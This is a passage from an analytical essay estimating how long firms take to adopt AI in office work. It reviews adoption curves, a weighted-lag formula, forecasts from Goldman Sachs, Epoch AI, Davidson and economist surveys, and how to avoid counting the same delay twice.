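| Delay to national output, back office only | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 17 weeks | Calculated from 2.7% of US wages |
| Delay to national output, all office work | 9 months | 1.9 years | 4.6 years | Calculated from 38% of wages, assuming every office has the same lag |

Two years is close to the shortest plausible lag for half of all large firms, since the earlier estimate was that one firm moving quickly would need 16 months. For someone who expects the capability in 2046, all three dates would be 18 years later, or somewhat less than that if firms use the extra time to prepare.

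The last two rows follow from a simple model. Suppose AI's gain in each part of the economy grows by g percentage points a year once that part starts using it. Part i has a share sᵢ of the economy and starts Lᵢ years late. By year t after the capability date, the national gain is the sum over all parts:

Σ sᵢ × g × (t − Lᵢ) = g × (t − Σ sᵢLᵢ)

The national gain lags by the average of the lags in each part of the economy, weighted by share of wages. A back office with 2.7% of wages and a lag of five years contributes 0.027 × 5 = 0.135 years, or about seven weeks. The lag in accounts departments is weak evidence of the lags in construction or nursing.

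The formula holds only once every part has started. Two years after the capability date, with offices still waiting to begin, the national gain would be 62% of what it would otherwise have been. That is a delay of about nine months, not the 1.9 years the formula gives, so a forecast with an early or low threshold needs a smaller adjustment. Where slow work holds up other people's work, as loan approvals can, the delay is longer than the share of wages implies.

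### Generative AI since November 2022 as a test

Generative AI is already four years old, so we can check the lags of older technologies against its history. The table shows how far S/4HANA and RPA had each spread 3.3 years after release, calculated from the growth rates estimated earlier. Generative AI was that old in March 2026, when KPMG surveyed finance departments.

| 3.3 years after release | S/4HANA's curve | RPA's curve | Generative AI in finance departments |
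|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed or started | 12% | 35% | 64%, or 88% with pilots |
| Scaled use | 5% | 1% | 29% said they were scaling it |

Both curves are far too slow to match the reported adoption of generative AI. Differences between the surveys explain some of the gap. But even if half of the departments that claimed to be scaling generative AI were not, the share doing so would still be about three times what S/4HANA's curve implies.

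The ERP record is a better guide to impact. An average ERP project that started in November 2022 would have produced its first benefits in June 2025. A firm that began deciding in November 2022 and followed Scientific-Atlanta's calendar would see them between October 2027 and September 2028. Around the start of 2026, nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the national evidence, mostly in June. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI little or not at all, and that the effects on jobs and productivity were small. They attributed the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

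Estimates based on workers' hours suggest that AI has already had some impact. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a calculation that generative AI use in August 2024 was enough to raise US labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. A table from the investment firm Apollo (Apollo Academy, 2026) lists a later estimate, by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that productivity was 1.1% above its level before AI. These calculations start from how much people use the tools, so they assume that employers turn the saved time into output. They would count Marlow's half-hour a week per person, even though it changed nothing in the firm's accounts.

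The absence of impact by 2026 matches the ERP lag but only weakly supports it, because it fits a lag of five years as well as one of forty. The lag's starting date is also doubtful. Agents are far newer than the first chatbots, so the lag for running a whole close may have barely begun. The test does count against using ERP and RPA to predict how fast departments start using AI, and the thirteen years in the high case are probably too long for that purpose.

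The next three years will be more informative. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% by about the start of 2029, or just under half a point a year. In 2023 Goldman Sachs expected the first measurable effect on US output and productivity in 2027, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. If neither gain has appeared by 2029, the low case, counted from 2022, will look too optimistic.

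### Eight to twelve years, or decades

Goldman Sachs has since published a longer estimate. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a research note in which the bank's Elsie Peng compared productivity across industries after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. Computers slightly reduced productivity for four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. If AI follows the same schedule from ChatGPT's release in 2022, clear gains should arrive around 2030 and peak around 2034.

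Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Semiconductors and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, many applications needed a critical mass of users, and firms had to reorganise. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and new ways of working, and spending on reorganisation did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

Only the need to reorganise clearly applies to a finance department now. Its staff can open a new model in a browser, and an agent that reconciles Marlow's bank account is useful even if no other firm has one. That suggests eight years is too long for the back office. But Peng finds that spending on reorganisation is growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s, although official statistics may miss some of it.

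Slow adoption is only one reason AI has had no visible effect on national output. Tom's Guide reports that Goldman's Jan Hatzius blames imports for much of the weakness in AI's contribution to US growth in 2025, since American spending on AI equipment adds mostly to output in Taiwan and South Korea. A forecaster who attributed the whole shortfall to slow adoption would overestimate the adoption lag.

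In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay of decades. Their main precedent is the electric dynamo, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics. The same delay, counted from November 2022, would end in about 2062. They also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still ran on decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which people will use them.

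This is good evidence about decisions such as whether a bank should lend to someone, but weaker evidence about tasks such as matching an invoice to an order, where a clerk can see a mistake and reverse it. The electricity example also shows when the gains from rebuilding an organisation arrive, which can be long after the first saving of hours. Hours could therefore fall by 2033 even if the back office is not transformed until the 2050s.

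The AI as Normal Technology guide does not name a year. It says the world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025, and that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 are meaningful only to people who expect superintelligence. Its estimate is therefore useful as a view of what sets the pace of AI's impact, but not as a number of years to add to a forecast.

### Growth models without an adoption lag

Two well-known models of AI and economic growth almost entirely omit the adoption lag, so a forecaster who uses them has to add one.

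Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how spending on chips and research lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips. The model includes one kind of delay, since building factories, chips and other equipment quickly costs more than building them slowly. But once AI can do a task and there is enough computing power to run it, firms in the model automate the task immediately. Workers whose tasks disappear either move to other tasks at once or leave the workforce for good. Epoch AI says it may later add rules that stop firms from automating certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges.

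GATE therefore forecasts fast growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which uses the model's default settings, annual growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Adding the middle lag of five years to the office share of that growth would not double-count a delay already in the model. Five years might even be too little, because higher output in GATE pays for the next round of AI investment, so a delay in output would also slow AI development. However, as Epoch AI points out, the model also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which makes its growth forecasts too slow.

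*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) estimates a median of about three years for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. Its milestones count tasks that AI "could readily automate", meaning that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The definition therefore allows for up to a year of adjustment, but not for firms that have other priorities. Davidson's model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, and he says its rates of economic growth are too high for that reason.

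He lengthened his own estimate of takeoff by about 30%, partly to account for delays in using AI in AI research. A percentage is reasonable here because slow deployment in a laboratory delays the next capability. Marlow's lag should instead be added after the capability date, since slow deployment there doesn't delay new capabilities.

Davidson also points out that if firms deploy AI late, it may already be capable enough to threaten humanity by the time it adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Someone who waits for a large economic impact before preparing for dangerous capabilities could therefore be too late, and a longer adoption lag makes that more likely.

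### Surveys of economists and forecasters

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) between October 2025 and February 2026. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all clerical workers, among others, is as reliable as people and costs about the same. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average.

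The researchers told respondents that these scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms and integration could delay real use. Respondents then forecast economic growth, so their forecasts already include any such delays they expect. The median economist forecast annual growth of 2.5% by 2030 overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario.

The later figures suggest that economists doubt the size of AI's effect as well as its timing. In the rapid scenario, their median for 2045–49 is only 3.5%, at least fourteen years after the capability arrives, which is longer than the high case in the worked example. The AI specialists' median rises from 3.7% to 5.3%. If a long lag were the economists' main objection, their later figure should be well above the earlier one, unless they expect most of the gain to come and go in the 2030s, which the survey didn't cover. Karger and colleagues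 also found that experts' disagreement came mostly from different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from views about how soon it would arrive. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, so its medians may not represent either profession.

Moll and Imas think AI capabilities are already rising rapidly, but they call economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", but slow adoption is only part of their case. They think double-digit growth would also require people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, firms to find buyers for the extra output, AI-driven cyberattacks to do little damage, and automated research to speed up technology enormously. Even if agents could eliminate the adoption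 lag, these other objections would remain.

The most recent survey is less useful for timing. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports the views of 94 economists, published by the Financial Times in October 2026. Of these, 54% expect many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. "Significantly" has no stated size, so the result is compatible with both Goldman's dates and a much smaller effect.

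### Counting the same delay twice

The safest way to find out whether a forecast includes friction is to look for its assumption about adoption. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which use the same formula and reach very different results because their inputs differ. A simple formula of this type is

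productivity gain = share of work AI can do × share of that work where firms use it × cost saving

Suppose AI can do 40% of all work and saves 20% of the cost of that work. If firms use AI for all of that work, the gain is 8%. If they use it for a third, the gain is about 2.7%. Slow adoption affects the forecast through the share of that work for which firms use AI.

According to the consultancy Continuum Economics, optimists assume that 50% of exposed sectors will adopt AI within ten years of ChatGPT's release, while most mainstream economists assume 30% to 35%, based on the spread of computers and the internet. The optimists' assumption implies a lag of ten years before half of users adopt, which is already longer than the middle case's starting figure. A share of 33% after ten years implies a lag of 11 to 12 years, if adoption follows a logistic curve with a growth rate between 0.29 (the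 rate for S/4HANA) and 0.56 (the rate for RPA at scale).

Adding five more years to a forecast of this kind would count the same delay twice and cut the estimates by more than two-thirds. On the same curves, the share after ten years would fall from 33% to between 3% and 10%, and the productivity gain would fall from 2.6% to between 0.2% and 0.8%.

The Apollo table lists each forecast's assumptions, so readers can quickly check what it assumes about adoption. Acemoglu's forecast, 0.07 percentage points a year, assumes slow diffusion and little reorganisation. A 2023 forecast by Baily and colleagues, which peaks at 0.5 points, assumes that AI spreads about as widely as information technology did in the late 1990s. But compilations can be wrong. Apollo gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, while Karger and colleagues give it as 0.5 to 1.3, so anyone relying on a figure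 should look it up in the original paper.

The equivalent check for a model is whether it has a setting that controls how long firms take to use AI that already works. Without one, the model has no adoption lag. For a survey, the instructions to respondents matter more than the headline. An estimate based on history, such as Goldman's, already includes past frictions, some of which no longer apply. The table lists what each forecast needs to give a date for economic impact.

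| Forecast | What it describes | Friction already included | Lag to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 8 to 12 years | Productivity gains | All the delays of the computer era | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, decades | Transformative effects | Yes, as the main argument | None |
| *GATE* | Growth as AI automates tasks | Only the cost of building equipment quickly | All of it |
| Davidson, about 3 years | Tasks AI could readily automate | Up to one year | All but one year |
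| Karger and colleagues, scenarios | Capabilities by 2030 | None | All of it |
| Karger and colleagues, growth | Growth by 2030 and 2050 | Whatever respondents expected | None |
| Moll and Imas, 4% to 5% | Growth over 10 to 15 years | Yes, among other limits | None |
| Mainstream ten-year productivity forecasts | Productivity gains | Adoption of 30% to 35% | None |

The two rows for Karger and colleagues show that how much to lengthen a forecast depends on what it predicts as well as who made it. If the rapid scenario came true at the end of 2030, a finance director could add the middle lag of five years and expect half of large firms to have cut a quarter of their back-office hours by the end of 2035. But an economist who pushed back the 3.3% growth forecast for the same scenario by five years would be correcting for a delay that the respondents had already considered.
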